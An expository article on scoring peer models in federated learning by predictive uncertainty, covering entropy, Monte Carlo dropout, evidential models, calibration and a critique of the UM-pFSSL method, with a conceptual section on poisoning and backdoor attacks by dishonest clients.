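# Choosing trustworthy peer models in federated learning by their predictive uncertainty, and when it fails

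## Federated learning and the choice of whom to learn from

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, or clients, may be phones, smartwatches, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because typed messages and photographs make good training data but are often too private or too large to upload.

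In that original scheme, every client ends up with the same model. Later schemes let each client keep its own model and choose which other clients, its peers, to learn from. To choose, a client needs a way to judge their models. One proposal is to run a peer's model on the client's own unlabelled data and trust it more when its predictions are less uncertain. Whether this is sound depends on how federated training works and what a client wants from a peer.

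### One round, with a server and without

Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, proceeds in rounds. A central server holds the current model. At the start of a round it picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them that model. Each chosen client then makes several passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters a little at each step to reduce the model's error, and sends the result back. Finally the server averages what it receives. If all $K$ clients take part, and client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, the new model is

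$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k},$$

so a client with a thousand examples counts ten times as much as a client with a hundred. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

It isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair's parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error over the whole training set than either original network. Federated averaging gives its clients a common starting point every round, which is why averaging mostly works there. But averaging parameters is different from combining the models' predictions, so a peer's model that works well alone can still make the average worse.

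The server is also a weak spot. If it fails, or if an attacker takes it over, training stops or the shared model is compromised, as *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Decentralised federated learning removes it, and clients exchange models directly over a network in which each has a limited set of neighbours. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT*, describe a typical round: every client trains on its own data, sends its parameters to its neighbours and collects theirs, then combines what it has collected with its own model. The combining step for client $i$ is usually a weighted average,

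$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is zero for every peer that client $i$ leaves out. Choosing whom to learn from means choosing these weights. A peer with a positive weight is a helper, and the number from which the client derives the weight is a trust score. There is no longer one model to get right, either: each client wants a model with low error on its own kind of data.

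A client can face the choice of whom to learn from even when there is a server. In *Uncertainty Minimization for Personalized Federated Semi-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Chen and Zhang, 2022), the server does little more than store models. Each client uploads a copy of its model, downloads copies of other clients' models, and picks its own helpers.

### Clients with different data

If someone shuffled all the data and dealt it out to clients at random, each client would hold a small representative sample of the whole. Such data are called IID (independent and identically distributed), and a client would have little reason to prefer one honest, well-trained peer to another. Real clients' data are non-IID, meaning the distribution differs from client to client. For wearable sensors, Rangwala and colleagues list reasons such as differences in how people move, where they wear the sensors, and how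 the hardware is calibrated.

Experimenters usually have to create these differences artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST collection of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. In one configuration, their network needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 173 on the two-digit split. But differences between clients don't always slow training. When the same team trained a text model on Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, one configuration reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds on the natural split and 192 on a shuffled, balanced one. They guessed that the natural split was faster because a few roles had many lines.

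Most later experiments use a dial instead of a fixed split. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's mix of classes $q$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p).$$

Here $p$ is the overall class mix, and $\alpha$, called partition α from here on, controls how closely each client's mix matches it. When partition α is very large, every client's mix matches $p$. As it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu and colleagues spread CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, over 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Adding momentum at the server, so that each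 update carries over part of the previous ones, raised accuracy to 76.9%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from the optimisation method and could be recovered without choosing peers.

The same partition $\alpha$ can produce different amounts of skew in different experiments. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the class proportions $p$, so with ten equally common classes, $\alpha = 1$ gives each class a parameter of 0.1. An experimenter who applies $\alpha$ to each class directly gives each a parameter of 1, which produces much milder skew. Also, $\alpha$ controls only which classes a client holds. Shi and colleagues distinguish this label skew from feature skew, where the same class looks different from client to client because of the scanner, the place or the photographer. Good results under label skew do not show that a scoring method can handle feature skew.

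### Many examples, few labels

A client usually needs labels, the correct answer for each example, to train a classifier. McMahan and colleagues assumed that users would produce these through normal activity. Typed text already contains the next word to be predicted, and a user who deletes or shares a photo has in effect labelled it. A chest scan doesn't get labelled this way, because somebody qualified has to look at it. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) notes that clients often lack the expertise or the incentive to label much data, yet more than half of the studies it covers gave their simulated clients well-labelled data.

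Where the labels are matters as much as how many there are. *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) sorts earlier work into three arrangements: every client has a few labels, some clients have all of them and the rest have none, or only the server has any. In the first arrangement, a client can check a peer's model against its own few labels, which an unlabelled client in the second cannot do.

The standard way to use unlabelled examples is to have a model label them. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on its own most probable class for each unlabelled example as if that were the true label, recomputing these pseudo-labels at every update. Their weight in training started at zero and rose slowly, because guesses from a barely trained network would do more harm than good. (Later writers, including Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*,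 also count the model's full set of class probabilities as a pseudo-label.) With 100 labelled MNIST digits, pseudo-labels lowered Lee's error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%. However, Lee tuned the settings on 1,000 further labelled digits, ten times the number used for training, and a client short of labels would not have these.

In federated learning, a client can get its pseudo-labels from a peer. If it chooses a bad helper, it trains on the helper's mistakes and may then pass them on when it labels data for others. Shi and colleagues warn that wrong pseudo-labels can spread through the whole federation in this way. The mistakes may also be hard to detect, because training on pseudo-labels pushes a network towards certainty whether or not the labels are right. In Lee's experiment with 600 labels, this training made the network's predictions on unlabelled digits far less spread across classes,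 and their average entropy (a measure of that spread) fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067.

### Competent, compatible, honest

"Trustworthy" covers three separate properties of a peer. A competent peer has trained its model well on its own data. A compatible peer has data similar enough to the client's that its model helps the client. An honest peer follows the protocol and sends the model it actually trained.

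Suppose a city hospital wants help reading chest scans of its adult patients. It has 40 labelled scans and 10,000 unlabelled ones, and three peers offer models:

- A nearby clinic treats the same sort of patients but has few scans and has barely trained its model. It is compatible and honest, and not yet competent.
- A children's hospital has an excellent model of children's chests. It is competent and honest but incompatible.
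- A saboteur sends a model that reads adult scans very well, except that it reports "healthy" whenever a small mark appears in one corner. By any test on ordinary scans this peer is competent and compatible.

If the hospital tests the three models on its 40 labelled scans, the saboteur's model scores best, and those from the clinic and the children's hospital both score badly. This ranking is close to the worst possible, and it doesn't distinguish the two honest peers, which need different treatment. The clinic's model may be worth using after twenty more rounds, while the children's hospital's model could keep training indefinitely without becoming more useful on adults.

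Rangwala and colleagues make a related objection to comparing gradients, the directions in which training moves each client's parameters. Two clients' gradients can disagree because the peer has trained well on different data or badly on similar data, and they hold that these cases require opposite decisions. The distinction is right, but it is less clear which peer to keep, because their own paper describes a peer with very different data both as a likely source of harm and as possibly valuable for robustness. In *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026) make the safer claim that a peer can be honest and well trained and still make the local model worse.

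Compatibility is also unlike the other two properties because it is a relation between two clients, and it need not run both ways. Rangwala and colleagues define it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, P_j)$, which is zero when clients $i$ and $j$ have the same distribution and grows as $j$'s distribution gives less probability to the cases $i$ meets. If $i$ is the children's hospital and $j$ is a general hospital that treats adults and children, the divergence is finite because the general hospital's patients include children. Swapping the two makes it infinite because the children's hospital has no adult patients. Neither hospital can calculate these divergences without the other's data, so every practical trust score is a proxy.

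### Dishonest peers

The literature on attacks has its own vocabulary:

- A Byzantine client may send anything at all, through a fault or through malice.
- In data poisoning, a client corrupts its training data and then trains on them as usual.
- In model poisoning, a client tampers directly with the parameters or updates that it sends.
- Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the client changes the labels of its examples and leaves the inputs alone.
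- A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing, like the mark in the corner of the scan.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats tampering directly with updates as strictly more powerful than poisoning the training data, and notes that a single malicious update may be enough to plant a backdoor. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to stamp a trigger on some training images, relabel them as the target class and train normally. Accuracy on clean inputs stays high, so a backdoor is harder to notice than an attack that lowers the model's overall accuracy. *CARVY-FL* adds that a malicious client may be either a fake one or a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over, so a client's good record is only limited evidence that it is safe.

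### Other ways to judge a peer

Uncertainty is a newer trust signal than most. The least demanding alternative is the distance between the peer's parameters and one's own. BALANCE, a defence discussed by both Rangwala and colleagues and Vaishnav and colleagues, drops peers whose models are too far away, and it needs no data beyond what the client has already used for training. However, honest clients with different data can also end up with distant models. Related methods compare each model with all the others. Krum picks the update closest to the others, and the trimmed mean discards extreme values of each parameter before averaging. These methods need several models at once, most of them honest and reasonably similar. Nakada and colleagues also note that an attacker can adjust an update so that it no longer stands out.

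The most direct signal is a model's loss on labelled data, which measures how far its predictions are from the known answers. UBAR screens models first by distance, then by loss. Loss mixes up competence and compatibility, but this hardly matters to a client that only wants to know whether a model works on its own cases. The client does need labelled data from its own distribution, and loss won't reveal a backdoor unless the test set contains the trigger.

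A third approach relies on a trusted dataset. In FLTrust, the server keeps a small clean dataset, trains a reference model on it and favours clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the reference model's update. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that such a dataset would have to resemble the clients' data, which the server never sees. In their system, the server builds a synthetic dataset from the global model's history and compares the clients' losses on it. A network with no server has no obvious party to hold either kind of dataset.

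For the city hospital, the most informative of these signals, the loss, depends on 40 labelled scans. If a peer's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 40 scans has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a peer at 80% could easily rank above one at 86%. A client with no labels can't compute the loss. A score that uses only the peer's predictions, such as how widely each prediction spreads its probability over the classes, doesn't need labels. The hospital can compute it on all 10,000 unlabelled scans, which removes most of the sampling noise, and it requires neither a trusted third party nor an honest majority. But the calculation never compares a prediction with the truth, so a model that is confidently wrong about the hospital's patients gets the same score as one that is just as confidently right.

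## What a model's uncertainty measures and how it is computed

For each scan, a classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per class. Predictive entropy turns this list into a single number that measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of $\ln C$ when all $C$ classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. With two classes, "healthy" and "diseased", a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693, (0.9, 0.1) has 0.325 and (0.99, 0.01) has 0.056. A client scores a whole model by averaging the entropy over the client's scans.

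### Two reasons for a spread-out prediction

Suppose a peer's model gives (0.5, 0.5) for one of the city hospital's scans. The scan may be so blurred that no model could do better, or the peer may have trained on children's scans and seen nothing like this one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the usual names for these two cases. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A client choosing peers cares mostly about epistemic uncertainty, because a blurred scan doesn't reflect badly on the peer's model.

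Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the type of model and the features it receives. For example, if the hospital added a second X-ray, taken from the side, some of the ambiguity that had looked irreducible would go away.

A single prediction doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. The standard approach is to collect several predictions for the same input, from different versions of the model that are all plausible given the training data. If every version outputs 50/50, the scan itself is probably ambiguous. If the versions contradict one another, the training data left the answer open. With $M$ versions, predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average $\bar p$, the split is

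$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of version, or how much the true label would reveal about which version is right. In practice one gets it by subtracting the average entropy from the total. Three pairs of predictions show how this works:

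| Two predictions for one scan | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

All three pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same predictive entropy. In the top row, learning that the patient is healthy would make one version nine times as likely as the other. In the middle row, it would not change how likely each version is, because both make the same prediction.

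In the bottom row, the two versions favour opposite diagnoses, yet the epistemic part is almost zero because each version's own prediction is uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the known weaknesses of mutual information, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the mathematics of the split but argues that its parts are poor measures of predictive uncertainty.

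An ordinary network gives only one prediction per input, so the epistemic part of its measured uncertainty is zero by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes of its single-point baseline. It is zero even if the network has learned little, so a client that wants to separate the epistemic part from the rest needs a way to get more versions of the network.

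### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's hidden units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any particular combination of them. Practitioners normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. The client runs the model on the same input many times, with different units off in each pass, and treats the passes as the versions in the formula above. It averages their predictions and computes the entropy of the average. Gal and Ghahramani justified this by arguing that it approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all settings of the parameters, weighted by how plausible the training data make them.

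The method suits federated learning because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a peer sends only its usual parameters. The receiving client does the extra computation. With 50 passes per scan, the city hospital would run each peer's model 500,000 times to score it on 10,000 scans.

The passes in Monte Carlo dropout are all variations on one trained network, and they tend to resemble one another. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method therefore tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly on inputs far from the training data. This matters for choosing peers because a client most needs a warning when the peer's training data were very different from its own. The size of the estimate also depends on the dropout rate, so scores for two peers that use different rates aren't comparable.

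Deep ensembles, which consist of several networks trained from different random starting points, usually give better uncertainty estimates. But an ensemble commonly has five networks, and each peer would have to train and send all of them.

### Evidential models

An evidential model gets an uncertainty estimate from a single pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, changed the last layer of a classifier so that it outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. This is the same family of distributions that experimenters use to spread classes over clients, but here it describes which class probabilities are plausible for one input, and the $\alpha_k$ have nothing to do with partition α. If $S$ is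 the sum of the $\alpha_k$, the model's prediction for class $k$ is the mean $\alpha_k/S$, and its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

Later work, such as *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), calls this quantity vacuity. With no evidence, $S = K$ and the vacuity is 1. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give $S = 50$ and a vacuity of 0.2.

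Vacuity and entropy do not always rise and fall together. The table compares three possible outputs for a three-class problem. Its last two columns apply the standard split to the whole Dirichlet distribution rather than to a finite set of versions.

| Dirichlet parameters | Entropy of the mean prediction | Vacuity | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
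| (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 1.099 | 0.25 | 1.020 | 0.079 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.566 | 0.25 | 0.496 | 0.070 |

With Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1) the model has no evidence, and with (4, 4, 4) it has three units for each class. Both predict one third for every class, so entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.099, in both cases and can't distinguish them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls these outputs "balanced and uncertain" and "balanced and certain". Vacuity does distinguish them, but it depends only on the total amount of evidence, so it can't distinguish (4, 4, 4), where the evidence conflicts, from (10, 1, 1), where it all points to one class.

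Evidence is a number that the network learns to output, not a count of similar training examples. The loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose combines the squared error between the mean prediction and the true label, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. They phased in the penalty over the first ten passes through the training data because, at full strength from the start, it might have pushed the network to output no evidence for any example it still misclassified.

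As an illustration, they rotated an image of the digit 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 at rotations between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, assigning high probability to these wrong answers. The evidential model's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. A client would want a peer's model to behave this way on unfamiliar data, but the loss doesn't guarantee it because it covers only training examples. Evidential models were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images in a benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026).

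### One quantity, two wrong names

Papers on choosing peers don't use these terms consistently. Shi and colleagues call the entropy of the averaged dropout prediction epistemic uncertainty, while Rangwala and colleagues, who use evidential models, call the entropy of the mean prediction aleatoric uncertainty. Neither name fits, because in the standard split this entropy is the total uncertainty, which includes both kinds. For example, the rows for (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4) have the same entropy but different aleatoric and epistemic parts.

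Rangwala and colleagues base their trust score on vacuity, so their name for the entropy doesn't affect the score. Shi and colleagues include the entropy itself in their score, which lowers a peer's score for blurred scans as well as unfamiliar ones. I expect this to do little harm when a client tests every peer on the same scans, since a blurred scan should raise the entropy of all good models. It is more of a problem when a scheme compares entropies that different clients computed on different data.

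### Calibration

None of these measures uses the correct answer. Their link to accuracy is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its predictions are correct. If a peer's model is calibrated on the city hospital's scans, it is right on about 80% of the scans to which it assigns a top probability of 80%, and its average confidence over all the scans is about equal to its accuracy. The hospital could therefore rank calibrated peers by accuracy without labels.

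The hospital needs labels to check calibration, however. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the hospital sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 of 100 scans and gets 48 of them (80%) right, and assigns 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

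Confidence can also change while accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling, a common way to repair calibration, divides a network's raw class scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Dividing by 2 turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.75, 0.25) and raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.562. Dividing by 0.5 instead gives about (0.988, 0.012) and an entropy of 0.066. Two models that agree on every diagnosis can therefore have very different entropy scores.

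Practitioners normally fit the constant on labelled data, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a model calibrated on those data may not stay calibrated when the distribution changes. For example, a children's hospital could carefully calibrate its model on children and in good faith send out a model that is overconfident on adults.

### Whose model, on whose data

Federated learning schemes use uncertainty in at least three ways, which differ in who runs which model on which data and in what a dishonest client can falsify.

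A client can measure the uncertainty of a peer's model by running it on the client's own data, as both Shi and colleagues and Rangwala and colleagues propose. The result can reflect the peer's compatibility as well as its competence. Because the client computes the uncertainty itself, the peer can't misreport it. However, the peer could alter its model to produce confident predictions before sending it. Scaling up the output layer would be enough, since this has the same effect as dividing the raw scores by a small constant.

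A client can also privately measure its own model's uncertainty on its own data. It could use the result to decide which scans it needs help with, or as a baseline for judging peers. Shi and colleagues' scheme includes the client's own model among the candidate helpers, so a peer can label a scan only if its prediction has lower entropy than the client's own. No one reports an uncertainty value, so a peer has none to falsify. But if the client has already averaged the peer's parameters into its own model, the peer has influenced the baseline too. Even without such interference, an overconfident client will prefer its own wrong labels to better ones.

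In the remaining method, each contributor measures its uncertainty about its own model and reports it to a server, which uses the reports as weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) tested this on detecting "fidgety" movements in young infants. Assessors look for these movements because the absence of them is one of the strongest early predictors of cerebral palsy. The study trained networks to detect them in five-second clips, using body positions extracted from video. Its main experiments used 1,346 clips of 36 infants, divided among three simulated clients, with all of an infant's clips assigned to the same client.

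In each round, client $i$ trained the shared model on its own clips and then ran 50 dropout passes on its own validation clips, which it had held out from training. It sent the server its parameters, its number of training clips $n_i$ and its mean predictive entropy $H_i$. The server then averaged the models with weights

$$w_i = \frac{n_i/(H_i+\epsilon)}{\sum_j n_j/(H_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Halving a client's entropy therefore roughly doubles its weight before normalisation. A variant also used the client's validation loss $L_i$ and made the weight proportional to $n_i/(1 + 0.25(L_i + H_i))$.

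The study varied how it divided the infants among the three clients for training and for testing. Accuracy on the combined test clips was as follows:

| Method | Train 1:1:1, test 2:1:1 | Train 2:1:1, test 2:1:1 | Train 2:1:1, test 1:1:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 78.2% | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| Federated averaging | 85.3% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| Entropy weights | 86.3% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Entropy and loss weights | 86.4% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

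Training together raised accuracy by at least 7 points. Entropy weighting had a much smaller effect, gaining about 1.0 and 0.4 points over federated averaging in two of the divisions and losing 0.6 in the other. One point is about 13 clips. The study averaged over three random seeds but gave no margins of error for accuracy, so these differences are weak evidence that the weighting helped.

The separately trained models had the lowest accuracy in every division, and also the lowest mean uncertainty on the test clips. In the first division their mean was 0.0826, against 0.0938 for federated averaging. By median, the order reverses (0.0745 against 0.0615), and the separately trained models are the most uncertain of all. The weighting formula uses the mean, which a few very uncertain clips can raise enough to change which model looks more confident. These results show that lower mean uncertainty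 need not go with higher accuracy, but they compare ways of training, so they don't directly show that the server favoured the wrong client within a round. According to the study, a low-entropy model may also be overconfident and wrong when the data change.

Even when clients report it honestly, $H_i$ differs from the peer scores of Shi and colleagues because each client computed it on its own infants. It therefore does not measure whether a client's model suits other clients' infants. A children's hospital in a scheme like this would report low entropy and get a high weight, however badly its model did on adults. A clinic with blurry videos might get a low weight even if it had trained as good a model as its data allowed.

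Dishonest reports are a more serious problem, because the server has no clips on which to check them. If three clients have equal amounts of data and the same true entropy, each should get a third of the weight. If one of them reports a tenth of its true entropy, it gets about 83%. Clients can already gain weight in plain federated averaging by overstating $n_i$, but entropy weighting gives them a second number to misreport. The variant with the validation loss limits the effect of false entropies. Two-class entropy can't exceed 0.693, so a client that falsely reports zero raises its weight before normalisation by at most 17%, although it could also understate its loss.

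## Scoring peers on unlabelled data with entropy

Shi and colleagues built UM-pFSSL (uncertainty minimization for personalized federated semi-supervised learning) around running peers' models on a client's own data. They designed it for federations in which professional institutions have labelled most of their data, less expert organisations have labelled some easy cases, and individual users have labelled nothing.

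### The score

Client $k$ gives peer $j$ the trust score

$$s_k(j) = (1-\mu_k)\left(1-\frac{\bar H_k(j)}{\ln C}\right) + \mu_k\,\mathrm{Acc}_k(j).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of client $k$'s examples that have labels, and $\mathrm{Acc}_k(j)$ is the fraction of those that peer $j$'s model gets right. $\bar H_k(j)$ is the mean predictive entropy of peer $j$'s model on client $k$'s unlabelled examples, which the client computes with Monte Carlo dropout. Dividing it by $\ln C$, the maximum for $C$ classes, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. A client therefore scores peers by entropy alone if it has no labels, and by accuracy alone if all its examples are labelled.

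Shi and colleagues' printed formula uses the sum of the entropies instead of the mean, which can't be what they intended. If a peer's model gave (0.9, 0.1) for each of 10,000 unlabelled scans, the sum divided by $\ln 2$ would be about 4,690, and the entropy part of the score would be about −4,689. With the mean, the entropy part is 0.53, and the score stays between 0 and 1, as their later argument requires.

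Suppose peer A's model is fairly certain on the client's data but often wrong on its labelled examples, while peer B's model is less certain and more accurate:

| | Normalised entropy | Accuracy | Score at μ = 0.2 | Score at μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Peer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

At μ = 0.2, for instance, peer A scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. The two peers tie at μ = 0.5, so a client with labels for less than half of its data ranks A higher, even though B's accuracy on the labelled examples is 30 percentage points higher.

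For the city hospital, with 40 labelled scans and 10,000 unlabelled ones, μ is about 0.004. A peer that got every labelled scan right would gain only 0.002 over a peer that got half right, so the hospital would in effect be ranking peers by entropy. Forty labels are weak evidence, but they deserve more weight than that. Because μ is the labelled share of a client's data, it doesn't reflect how many labels the client has. A client with 1,000 labelled and 99,000 unlabelled examples could estimate a peer's accuracy to within a point or two, but the formula gives that estimate a weight of 1%. With eight labelled examples and two unlabelled ones, the estimate would be close to useless but would get a weight of 80%.

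### Finding helpers and using them

Each client keeps a list of five helpers, one of which is its own model. Before the first round, all clients train for a while on their own data, so that nobody has to score an untrained model. After that, training goes as follows:

1. **Search.** In each of the first 30 rounds, every client scores the helpers on its list and marks the two lowest, never its own model. It downloads two other models at random from the server, scores them too, and swaps one in wherever it beats a marked helper.
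2. **Refresh.** Every ten rounds, the client fetches new copies of its better helpers' models, skipping any that haven't changed.
3. **Average.** A random tenth of the clients train in each round. Each of them first averages the parameters of the models on its list, weighted by their scores. If the list still has gaps, it fills them with random peers.
4. **Label.** For every unlabelled example, the client compares the helpers' predictions and keeps the one with the lowest entropy. The pseudo-label is that helper's full set of class probabilities.
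5. **Train.** The client trains on its true labels and its pseudo-labels, then uploads the result.

The training loss in the last step is $\mu_k \mathcal{L}^s + (1-\mu_k)\mathcal{L}^u$, where $\mathcal{L}^s$ is the loss on the true labels and $\mathcal{L}^u$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the client's predictions and the pseudo-labels. A client with few labels therefore relies on entropy to pick helpers and then learns mostly from their predictions.

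The trust score affects who gets onto the list and how much each helper counts in the average, but the labelling step uses entropy alone. At μ = 0.8, peer B has the higher score, which gives the client good evidence that A is the worse labeller. If both peers are on the list, A will probably still supply more of the pseudo-labels because its predictions are usually more certain.

The averaging weights are also fairly even. If A and B were the only two helpers, A would get 57% of the weight at μ = 0.2 and 44% at μ = 0.8, so getting onto the list matters much more than the exact score. The search for helpers also ends early. Only a tenth of the clients train in each round, so by round 30 the average client has trained about three times, not counting the warm-up, and training continues until round 200. In the hospital example, the nearby clinic's model might become useful at round 60, after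 the city hospital has stopped looking.

### Where intuition replaces proof

Shi and colleagues justify the score with a result from domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained on one distribution works on another. For any model $h$ in a given class of models,

$$\epsilon_k(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_j(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_k, P_j) + \lambda_j.$$

The left side is the model's error on client $k$'s data, and $\epsilon_j(h)$ is its error on peer $j$'s data. The divergence $d$ measures how much the two clients' inputs differ in ways that matter to this class of models. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on client $k$'s inputs and how often they disagree on peer $j$'s. $\lambda_j$ is the lowest combined error that a single model could reach on both clients' data, which neither client can observe.

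For a combination of several helpers, Shi and colleagues average the right side over the helpers and add a term for sampling error. They also derive a second bound from the helpers' average error on client $k$'s own $m$ labelled examples, with a sampling term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. With many labels, this second bound is tight and accuracy is a good guide, but with few it is too loose to be much use, and the client has to rely on the first bound and its divergence.

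Since the client can't calculate this divergence without the peer's data either, Shi and colleagues replace it with the entropy part of the score (one minus the normalised entropy), where a high value stands for a small divergence. They support this with the intuitions that the value should be 0 if the two clients' data have nothing in common, 1 if the data are the same, and in between if they partly overlap.

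The second intuition fails even for an ideal peer. If two hospitals have identical data and some of the scans are ambiguous, a well-calibrated model has entropy above zero on those scans, so the value is below 1. The first intuition requires a model to be maximally uncertain about anything unfamiliar, but even an honestly trained network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar data. When that happens, the client picks the most overconfident peer.

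The theory and the algorithm also differ in other ways. The bounds apply to an equal average of the helpers' predictions, while the algorithm takes a weighted average of their parameters. The first bound includes each helper's error on its own data, which the score omits. The second bound depends on the number of labels, which is a reason to weight accuracy by $m$ rather than by the labelled share μ. So the theory reasonably motivates using both labelled and unlabelled data, but it doesn't show that low entropy identifies a compatible peer.

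### Results with honest clients

The main experiments had 100 simulated clients and used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Two further experiments used medical images from PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue, and OrganMNIST, which has eleven organs. These had 20 clients, all of which trained in every round. Shi and colleagues applied partition α to each class directly and tested each client on data with that client's own mix of classes.

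They drew each client's labelled share from a distribution weighted towards the extremes, so about a fifth of clients would have had labels for less than 10% of their data, and another fifth for more than 90%. On average, half of a client's data had labels, much more than at the city hospital.

Of the six rival methods that also learned from unlabelled data, three trained one shared model and three gave each client a model at least partly its own. All six used FixMatch, in which a model's confident prediction for a lightly altered image becomes the label for a heavily altered version of it. Clients in the rival methods therefore also learned from pseudo-labels, but didn't ask selected peers for them. The table gives UM-pFSSL's best test accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs, with its lead over the best of these rivals in brackets:

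| Dataset | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.00 (+2.23) | 80.93 (+1.71) | 81.16 (+0.68) | 81.49 (−0.39) |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.14 (+1.77) | 52.24 (+1.96) | 52.83 (+0.37) | 54.03 (−0.62) |
| PathMNIST | 78.64 (+4.39) | 79.83 (+4.64) | 80.94 (+2.56) | 81.47 (+2.14) |
| OrganMNIST | 86.62 (+5.08) | 87.23 (+3.95) | 87.68 (+2.16) | 88.53 (+2.60) |

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, UM-pFSSL even beat plain federated averaging, which reached 48.56% with every label available. This result reflects the weakness of a single shared model for very different clients as much as the choice of helpers.

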